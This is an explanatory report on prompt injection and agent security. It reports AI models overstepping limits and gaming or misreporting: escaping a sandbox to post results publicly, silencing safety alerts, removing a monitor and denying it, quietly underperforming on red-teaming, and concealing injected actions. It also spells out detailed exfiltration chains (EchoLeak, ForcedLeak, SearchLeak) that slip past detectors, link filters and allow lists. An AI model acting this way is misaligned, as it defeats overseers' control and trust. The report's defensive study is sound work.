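Even a perfect parser can approve a harmful series of actions if it checks them one at a time. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* reports that Claude Code's default list of safe commands was too broad before version 1.0.4, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. Programmers need to read files, and many commands that contact the network are harmless by themselves, but sending the contents of that file to that destination was harmful.

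The script trick in Cursor works in a similar way. If an agent is allowed to edit and run a project's tests, it can run a harmful command that is otherwise forbidden by writing it into a test and then running the tests.

A developer who reviews each entry separately won't notice most of these combinations. A list of 50 commands allows 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 sequences of three. Nearly all are harmless, but whether a sequence is harmful often depends on which file the agent read and where it sent the contents, and neither is on the list.

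### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of an attack getting past several defenses in a row. Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. The attacker is outside the employee's company and can only send an email. The attack works even if the employee never opens it.

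Copilot first has to retrieve the email when the employee asks about something else. The attacker makes the email very long and divides it into sections, each with an introduction presenting it as a guide to a common office topic, such as employee onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. If Copilot cuts emails into passages and compares their embeddings with the question, as Ravia assumes, a question about any of these topics may retrieve one of the passages.

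Microsoft's first defense was a detector meant to keep injections away from the model. The email got past it because the instructions seemed to be written for the recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. People send requests like that at work all the time. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

The instructions told Copilot to add the most sensitive information in its context to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address would send the information to the attacker. Copilot couldn't send email itself (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the attacker had to get the data out through its answer.

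The next defense was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, and the filter recognised the usual kind of Markdown link, which puts the address right after the link's text. It missed another kind that puts the address on a separate line further down. At this point the attack would have worked if the employee had clicked the link.

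Markdown can also display images, and a browser loads an image without waiting for a click. Aim Labs therefore had Copilot write the link as an image, again with the address on a separate line. This time the browser blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't in the content security policy of Copilot's web page, which lists where the browser may load images from.

The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched them for a service that would fetch another address on request. A SharePoint service did, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from the Teams service, which the policy allowed, and the service then contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen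 information.

The email also asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

The detector and the link filter both missed something they were supposed to catch, but the list of domains worked as Microsoft had configured it. The browser contacted only a permitted domain, but the list couldn't control what that domain did next.

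Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison's description seems more accurate, since the theft was a demonstration and the method wasn't new. EchoLeak was unusual because it needed no click and got past so many defenses.

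Reddy and Gujral recommend several remedies, including least privilege and access control based on where data came from. They also suggest marking outside text with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues advise against.

### A permitted domain that changed hands

A domain can also become dangerous when someone else buys it. The Hacker News (2025) describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The security company Noma reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. Many Salesforce customers use a web form to collect details from potential buyers, known as leads. Noma put instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters, according to a copy of the company's disclosure posted by Nytro (2025) as *ForcedLeak*. The instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to deal with that lead.

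The agent then looked up the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL. As in EchoLeak, a content security policy limited where the browser could load images from. But the policy permitted a domain whose registration had expired, as Willison notes in *ForcedLeak*. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the data.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the policy. In September 2025 it also began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. This second allow list would have blocked an image on an unlisted server even if the browser's policy had permitted it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* says administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, so the list will grow as companies connect more services. Somebody has to keep checking who owns each domain and whether it can relay data.

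### SearchLeak, a year after EchoLeak

In June 2026, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search repeated much of EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Varonis could steal data after an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. Unlike in the other cases, the text arrived in a link rather than in a document that Copilot retrieved.

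The instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line, which might contain a security code, in the address of an image. A Microsoft defense turned any HTML in the answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the defense took effect.

The request went to Bing, which the content security policy permitted. When Bing searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, it fetches the picture from that address. Here the address belonged to the attacker and contained the subject line. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, so fixing the Teams route hadn't removed the general problem.

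Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak. Taler says Microsoft rated it critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the employee has to click. Taler recommends checking lists of permitted domains for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. That is good advice, but a company can't easily find every such service on domains that other companies run.

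### Ever permitted, or permitted here

In all these cases, the list could determine only whether an action was ever acceptable. Let *a* be an action together with its arguments, *u* the user's request, and *s* the sources of the data that the action uses. A list computes

permitted = L(*a*)

while a capability-level control can compute

permitted = P(*a*, *u*, *s*)

An allow or deny list treats the same action the same way, even when it is right in one situation and wrong in another. A calendar assistant should delete an old planning file when an employee asks it to, but not when the only reason to delete it is a note in an outsider's invitation. The call to the delete tool is identical in both cases, so a list that permits the first also permits the second. A detector that reads only an email has the same limitation.

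Ravia describes EchoLeak in similar terms. An email from outside the company shouldn't be able to direct Copilot to data from inside it, which is the confused deputy problem again. Code can enforce such a rule only if it has a record of where the request and the data came from, which provenance labels are meant to provide.

The same gap can appear without any prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension had nine built-in tasks that a user could start with a click. All nine were permitted, but the extension didn't check whether the user had made the click, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's email.

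A developer can make a list more precise by adding rules about each tool's arguments. For example, a rule that the assistant may send mail only to company addresses would stop many data thefts, but it would also stop the assistant from answering a customer when an employee asks it to. If the developer then adds customers' addresses to the list, an injection can make the assistant send internal documents to customers.

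Asking a person to confirm an action is another way to supply the missing context. In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring confirmation before its agents could reset a password, cancel an order or take several other standard actions, because of the risk of prompt injection, according to its *Security Advisories*. The person confirming usually knows whether anyone asked for the action. But the company warned that agents would ask for confirmation more often, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

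### When a plain list is enough

If nobody ever needs an action, a list can forbid it in every context. Suppose the company decides that the calendar assistant should never delete files. The developer removes the delete tool, and the note in the invitation can no longer cause a deletion, however the model interprets it. This is more reliable than any of the detectors or trained models described so far, and it takes almost no effort.

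The most useful restriction is to give the agent no outgoing channel. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to stop an injection from stealing the data. He thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. A coding agent in a container with no network connection can't send a file to an attacker, however the command is written, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden network tools. An injection can still damage files in the container or slant the agent's answer.

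Developers have to look for outgoing channels outside the agent's tools. Copilot had no tool for sending email, but the browser that displayed its answers could load images. Many coding agents need to download software packages, and allowing access to a package site that also accepts uploads reopens an outgoing channel.

The calendar assistant could leak data through a less obvious channel, meeting updates. When someone moves a meeting, calendar software often emails an update to everyone invited, including people outside the company. If the assistant can read the planning file and edit the meeting's description, an injection could make it copy part of the file into that description, and the calendar software would then email it to the outsider who sent the invitation.

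## When the model itself breaks a rule or hides it

After the calendar assistant deletes the planning file, it tells the employee only that the meeting is now on Friday. The reply is true but leaves out the one action the employee would have objected to. Most of the defenses described so far work best when the model tries to follow its rules and accurately reports what it did. An injection can make the model break its rules and misreport its actions, and a model can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it.

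### What the defenses take for granted

A rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The developer can forbid the assistant to delete files unless the employee asks, but Kariyappa and Suh found that even a model that reasons its way to the right decision sometimes gives an answer that violates it.

An output filter inspects only what the model writes. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through Copilot's answer, so the link filter could have caught it. But if a model deletes a file and then writes only "The meeting is now on Friday", its answer contains nothing about the deletion that a filter could catch.

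Asking the employee to approve the deletion works better. But if the model writes the approval request, it can describe the file as an outdated copy, and the employee will probably agree. The developer can have ordinary code display the actual call, including the tool and file names, so that the model can't misdescribe it. The employee may still rely on the model to explain why the file should be deleted. Checking afterwards is harder. Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so users mostly judge an agent by its final answer.

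### Injected agents that hide the attack

Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in which contestants had to make an agent do something harmful without its user finding out. Gray Swan ran it for three weeks with government institutes and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

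Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the response had to score above 7 on each. One criterion always required the response not to reveal the injection or the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user, for example by presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. Seven scenarios used only the code check, so an attack could succeed in them without concealment.

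In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt for four of the models and the share of harmful actions in which the visible response also passed.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmful actions with a passing response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
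| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

Attacks on Kimi K2, an open model, succeeded 4.8% of the time. Gemini had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models and Opus the lowest. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

Dividing the first column by the second gives a rough estimate of how often the agent took the harmful action, about 16% of attempts for Gemini and 2% for Opus. Opus took the harmful action less often, and when it did, its response also passed less often, about a quarter of the time. Users might not have noticed the attack in the rest of those cases, because a response could also fail for giving a weak excuse. The shares may also be too high for every model, because contestants read the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging and had little reason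 to submit one that gave the attack away.

A passing response isn't necessarily dishonest, because an agent that mistook the injected text for a genuine instruction would have no attack to reveal. Many contestants told the agent to act silently, but those attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time, about as often as the rest, so an agent can apparently leave its user unaware of an attack without being told to.

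Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attack that works on the most resistant model is therefore likely to work on weaker ones. Newer models can be more resistant. Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

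Unlike most attackers, the contestants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Gray Swan also asked for the developers' separate filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single injected text. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so rates for newer models should follow.

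### Rules broken without an attacker

An ordinary instruction file can lead a model to break a rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on hard problems for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. A sandbox was supposed to block access to outside sites, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted the result publicly.

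This resembles an indirect prompt injection, because the model followed text it read while working instead of its instructions from OpenAI. But nobody wrote the contest's instructions to mislead a model, so a detector would have been wrong to flag them. Closing the submission didn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behavior. Forgetting could explain why the model posted to GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. Earlier models gave up at the same barrier. The persistence that helps a model solve hard problems seems to have helped this one break the rule.

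The July post also explains why approving actions one at a time isn't enough. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and the model worked around the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. It broke a rule but told the user what it was doing. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. The post gives no rates, but it reports that when OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones.

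A later model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, both exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

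These accounts all draw on a Wall Street Journal interview and give no figures, so it's hard to judge how much worse the model was than its predecessor. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, but that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage this while keeping an agent within its permitted scope.

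OpenAI's next models also gave incomplete reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This makes their summaries a less reliable basis for approving that work.

### Training against covert actions

Developers can train models to be more open about what they do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

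They wrote a short set of principles that prohibit covert actions and require the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read these principles and reason about them before acting. Other researchers separately built 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, to test whether the effect would carry over to new situations.

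| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in typical chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, though some serious failures remained. The last row comes from an internal OpenAI test based on realistic conversations, including ones where a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. In that test, the rate fell only by about half. OpenAI cautions that the two kinds of test use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement in chats was smaller.

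One possible reason is that the models noticed they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. The training also made these remarks more common. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, where fewer things suggest a test, though the study doesn't show how much. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model that hides things better can produce the same test results as one that has stopped hiding them.

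This problem has grown since then. Apollo found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

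Tests of prompt injection could overstate a model's resistance, since a model that recognises a benchmark may resist an injection there and follow a similar one in real use. Tests that use automated attackers may also be unreliable because many of those attackers are language models too. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A developer who used such a model to test a defense could conclude that the defense was stronger than it is.

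### Error, eagerness or intent

Researchers disagree about when to call any of this deception. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes two incidents inside OpenAI in October 2026 that show why. A researcher told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages, meaning it shouldn't leak employees' feedback. The agent later applied the order to automatic safety alerts too, so staff stopped receiving them. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra left a monitoring component out of code it was moving and didn't mention the change in its final report. When the user asked, it denied removing the component.

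Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Astra agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. OpenAI calls the agent's answer false but hasn't concluded that either agent meant to avoid oversight. It suggests they may have put the task first without understanding what the monitoring was for.

The agent's exact words leave some room for a mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* quotes it as saying that it did not remove "an enabled monitor", and the code it was copying from had no monitor configured, so it may have confused the two versions. However, Mynavi News reports that Astra had recognised during the work that the new code would lack monitoring. That makes simple ignorance unlikely, but it doesn't explain why the agent gave a false answer.

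*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that studies of scheming often describe models as having beliefs and goals when the results don't justify it. One of its examples is a study that used the term "evaluation awareness" for models' better than chance accuracy at identifying test transcripts. The same objection applies to the word "deliberately" in the definition of covert actions. OpenAI and Apollo relied on the models' written reasoning to judge whether an action was deliberate, and that reasoning is an imperfect guide.

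A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. This makes it especially hard to judge whether an injected agent is lying. If the calendar assistant accepts the note about company policy and tells the employee that the deletion was required, its statement is false, but the person who wrote the invitation is the one deceiving the employee.

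Researchers can try to separate the explanations by experiment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, moved responses labelled as deceptive into harmless tasks to test whether classifiers trained on a model's internal activations detect an intent to deceive or only the surface features of false statements. Injection detectors that react to the word "ignore" fail by relying on surface features in this way. Even a good experiment may not show where the behaviour came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that behaviour isn't evidence of a further goal of the model's own if a goal supplied by training, the prompt or the software around the model already explains it.

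Unclear instructions may help explain some cases. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet access, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model completed an unauthorized attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model stated in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or wasn't explicitly prohibited. AISI acknowledges that the model may have behaved this way partly because it recognised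 that it was in a simulation.

The right repair depends on the explanation. If the agent misunderstood, the developer can write clearer instructions. If it was too eager to finish, training can reward it for stopping to ask. If it were hiding its actions on purpose, good behaviour after either repair would be weak evidence that the repair had worked. A permission check outside the model can block the deletion of the planning file in all three cases, without anyone having to know which explanation is right.

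## Permissions enforced outside the model

A developer designing such a check starts by assuming that the attack on the model has succeeded. The assistant has read the note in the invitation and generated a call to delete the planning file. Ordinary code must determine whether the call may run, using only facts that the note can't change, such as what the employee asked for and who wrote each piece of text.

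### The reference monitor and the integrity rule

Narisetty and colleagues point out that this approach uses ideas that computer security has relied on since the 1970s. Anderson described a reference monitor as code that checks every access to a protected resource. Attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify. In an agent, the obvious place for it is between the model and the tools, because the program already handles every tool call there. Another language model would be a poor reference monitor, since an attacker could try to persuade that one too.

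The monitor also needs a policy. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975: give a program only the permissions its current job requires. The calendar assistant's job changes with every request, so its permissions should change as well. It may need to delete a file for one request but not for the next.

Biba's integrity model adds a rule about data. A program that reads untrustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and a program at a low level may not change anything at a higher one. Let *i*(*c*) be the level of the model's context, *i*(*d*) the level of a new piece of text, and *r*(*a*) the level that an action *a* requires. Then each time the model reads something,

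*i*(*c*) ← min( *i*(*c*), *i*(*d*) )

and the monitor permits *a* only if *i*(*c*) ≥ *r*(*a*).

The assistant starts at the employee's level, and reading the invitation lowers it to an outsider's level. Deleting a company file requires the employee's level, so the monitor blocks the deletion however the note is worded.

The same rule would also stop the assistant from moving the meeting, because it has to read the invitation first. Much of the work on outside controls is about getting the user's task done without breaking this rule.

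### Taking away one of three powers

The simplest designs limit what an agent can do. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions.

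The rule follows the same reasoning as Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers deleting files. Willison (2025) discussed the rule in his *Prompt injection* series of posts, together with the tests by Nasr and colleagues, which are a good argument for it.

The calendar assistant has all three properties. The company could take away its access to shared files, or have the employee approve its actions. The rule is easy to apply but coarse, and two properties can be enough to do damage. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads strangers' messages and edits a public web page could still deface the page.

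Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a June 2025 catalog of six design patterns by 11 authors from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The authors accept that an agent able to attempt any task can't be made safe with current models, so they restrict which tasks it can attempt. In all six patterns, untrusted text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

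| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Reacting to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any results | Changing the plan partway |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free discussion of the documents |
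| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Planning that depends on that text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that ordinary code then runs | Changing the program partway |
| Context minimization | The application drops text from the input once it has served its purpose | Detail in later steps |

A plan fixed in advance would stop the deletion, because the employee's request gives the model no reason to plan a deletion. But the note could still change the details of a planned action. If the plan is to read a customer's email and send a reply, an injection can affect what the reply contains.

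### One model to plan and one to read

Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern before the catalog appeared, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It was meant for assistants that read private mail, where a stranger's message might tell the assistant to delete everything. A privileged model has the tools and reads only what the user types, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

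Ordinary code passes information between the privileged and quarantined models without showing the privileged model untrusted text. If the quarantined model summarizes an email, the code stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that name to have the code display the summary to the user, but it never receives the summary itself, so instructions in the summary can't influence it.

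Having a privileged model plan the actions and a quarantined model read untrusted text protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to look up the address and send the file. But the quarantined model gets the address from the notes, and an attacker who can edit them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

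### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to fix this flaw (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). CaMeL keeps the two models and also records where every value came from.

Suppose the employee asks the calendar assistant to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday, at a time when the guests are free. The guests' free times are in the description, just above the note about deleting the planning file. The privileged model receives the request and a list of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It might look like this:

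```
meeting = find_event("project meeting", day="Thursday")
start = ask_quarantined_model(
    "When are the guests free on Friday?",
    meeting.description, output=Time)
move_event(meeting.id, day="Friday", start=start)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the calendar tool and attaches provenance labels to the result. These labels record a value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The label on the description shows that an outsider wrote it.

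Next, the quarantined model reads the description, including the note. The note may mislead the model completely, but the model has no tools and the program accepts only a time from it, so the worst it can do here is return the wrong time. The interpreter stores the time in `start` and gives it the description's labels, because the time came from the description.

Before the interpreter calls `move_event`, it runs that tool's policy, a Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A company would probably let guests influence the time of a meeting they are attending, so the policy allows the call and the interpreter moves the meeting.

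The file deletion fails at the first step because the privileged model finished the program before anything opened the invitation, and the program contains no deletion. The interpreter runs only what is in the program, so no policy has to block the deletion.

The labels matter when the program contains the dangerous action. Suppose the employee also asks the assistant to delete any files that the agenda lists as out of date. The program then includes a call to the delete tool, and the quarantined model takes the file name from the description. The attacker can choose that name, but its label shows that it came from an outside source, so the policy can refuse the call or ask the employee to confirm it. In the example with Bob, a policy that accepts only known addresses would likewise stop the document from being sent to an unknown one.

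The labels that specify who may read the data also prevent the leak through meeting updates. If only employees may read the planning file, the policy can block its text from being added to a description that the calendar software will email to an outsider.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such a planner mathematically. In its example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address stays untrusted as it moves through the program. The paper also proves a noninterference theorem, a kind of result that limits which outputs a given input can affect.

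### What CaMeL costs

Developers of controls outside the model usually measure their benefits and drawbacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack chat. Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with one of 36 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker, and places the injection in data that the agent will read. Predefined functions then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's. AgentDojo suits permission checks well because most of the attackers' goals involve tool calls.

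With OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%, according to figures from CaMeL's developers reported by Narisetty and colleagues. No injection succeeded within the developers' threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL failed about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent would have completed, and nearly tripled the cost. That seems worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but probably not for one that can do little harm. Part of the cost may be avoidable because reading is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper. It could also run on the user's computer, so that the company hosting the privileged model never receives the user's emails.

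The token counts don't include the work of writing policies. Someone has to decide, for every tool, which sources and readers are acceptable, and keep those decisions up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is still nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. If policies are too strict, users also get too many approval requests again.

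*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a purpose-built language, because Python's exceptions and dynamic types make it hard to prove where information can flow.

CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call in question. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL discovers this only at the end, after a long and expensive investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses an existing verification tool to search for a path that breaks a rule such as

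always( send\_money ⇒ not( recipient\_tainted or amount\_tainted ) )

If the tool finds such a path, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The check treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program in advance. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES so that an agent could choose its next step as it went along. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both systems use the dual-model pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

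FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read the result. For example, a text that combines a file for Ana, Ben and Chloe with a file for Ben, Chloe and Dev is for Ben and Chloe only:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

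Ordinary code then enforces two policies. The first allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows a call to send information only if every recipient is on the list of people permitted to read it. An injection can still influence the agent under the second policy, but the damage is limited because the agent can send a secret only to people already allowed to read it.

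If the planner read every tool result directly, its context would become untrusted almost immediately. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as the dual-model pattern does, and shows the planner the rest. The calendar assistant could find and move the meeting with the description still hidden. If the planner opened the description, its context would become untrusted, and the code would block any later call to delete a file.

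Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create an event if there is one. The planner can have a quarantined model read the emails and return only "true" or "false". An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but it's hard to fit an injection into one bit. FIDES can record each answer's type in its label, so a policy may accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source while refusing free text.

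Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded 152 times, but none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES when code enforced the policies. AgentDojo's automatic check counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they weren't real violations. The policies therefore provide the security, and FIDES recovers some of the utility lost by enforcing them.

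| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

These figures show the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack. The paper's summary says that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, meaning one under the same policies. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at working with variables.

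Many of the failures were intentional. In a banking task, the agent might have to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policies prevent it from making a payment after reading such a file. One task that the policies should have blocked succeeded by luck. The agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, and it judged the transaction by its amount without reading the untrusted subject line.

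The labels in this test were also unusually good, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attackers will put their text.

### Progent

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to replace the agent's planner. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a control that fits between an existing agent and its tools and doesn't track data. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, as an allow list does, but the rules are specific to the user's request.

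For the calendar assistant, one rule might allow `find_event` for the project meeting, and another might allow `move_event` only when the new day is Friday. Rules can use exact values, comparisons or regular expressions. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the employee's task.

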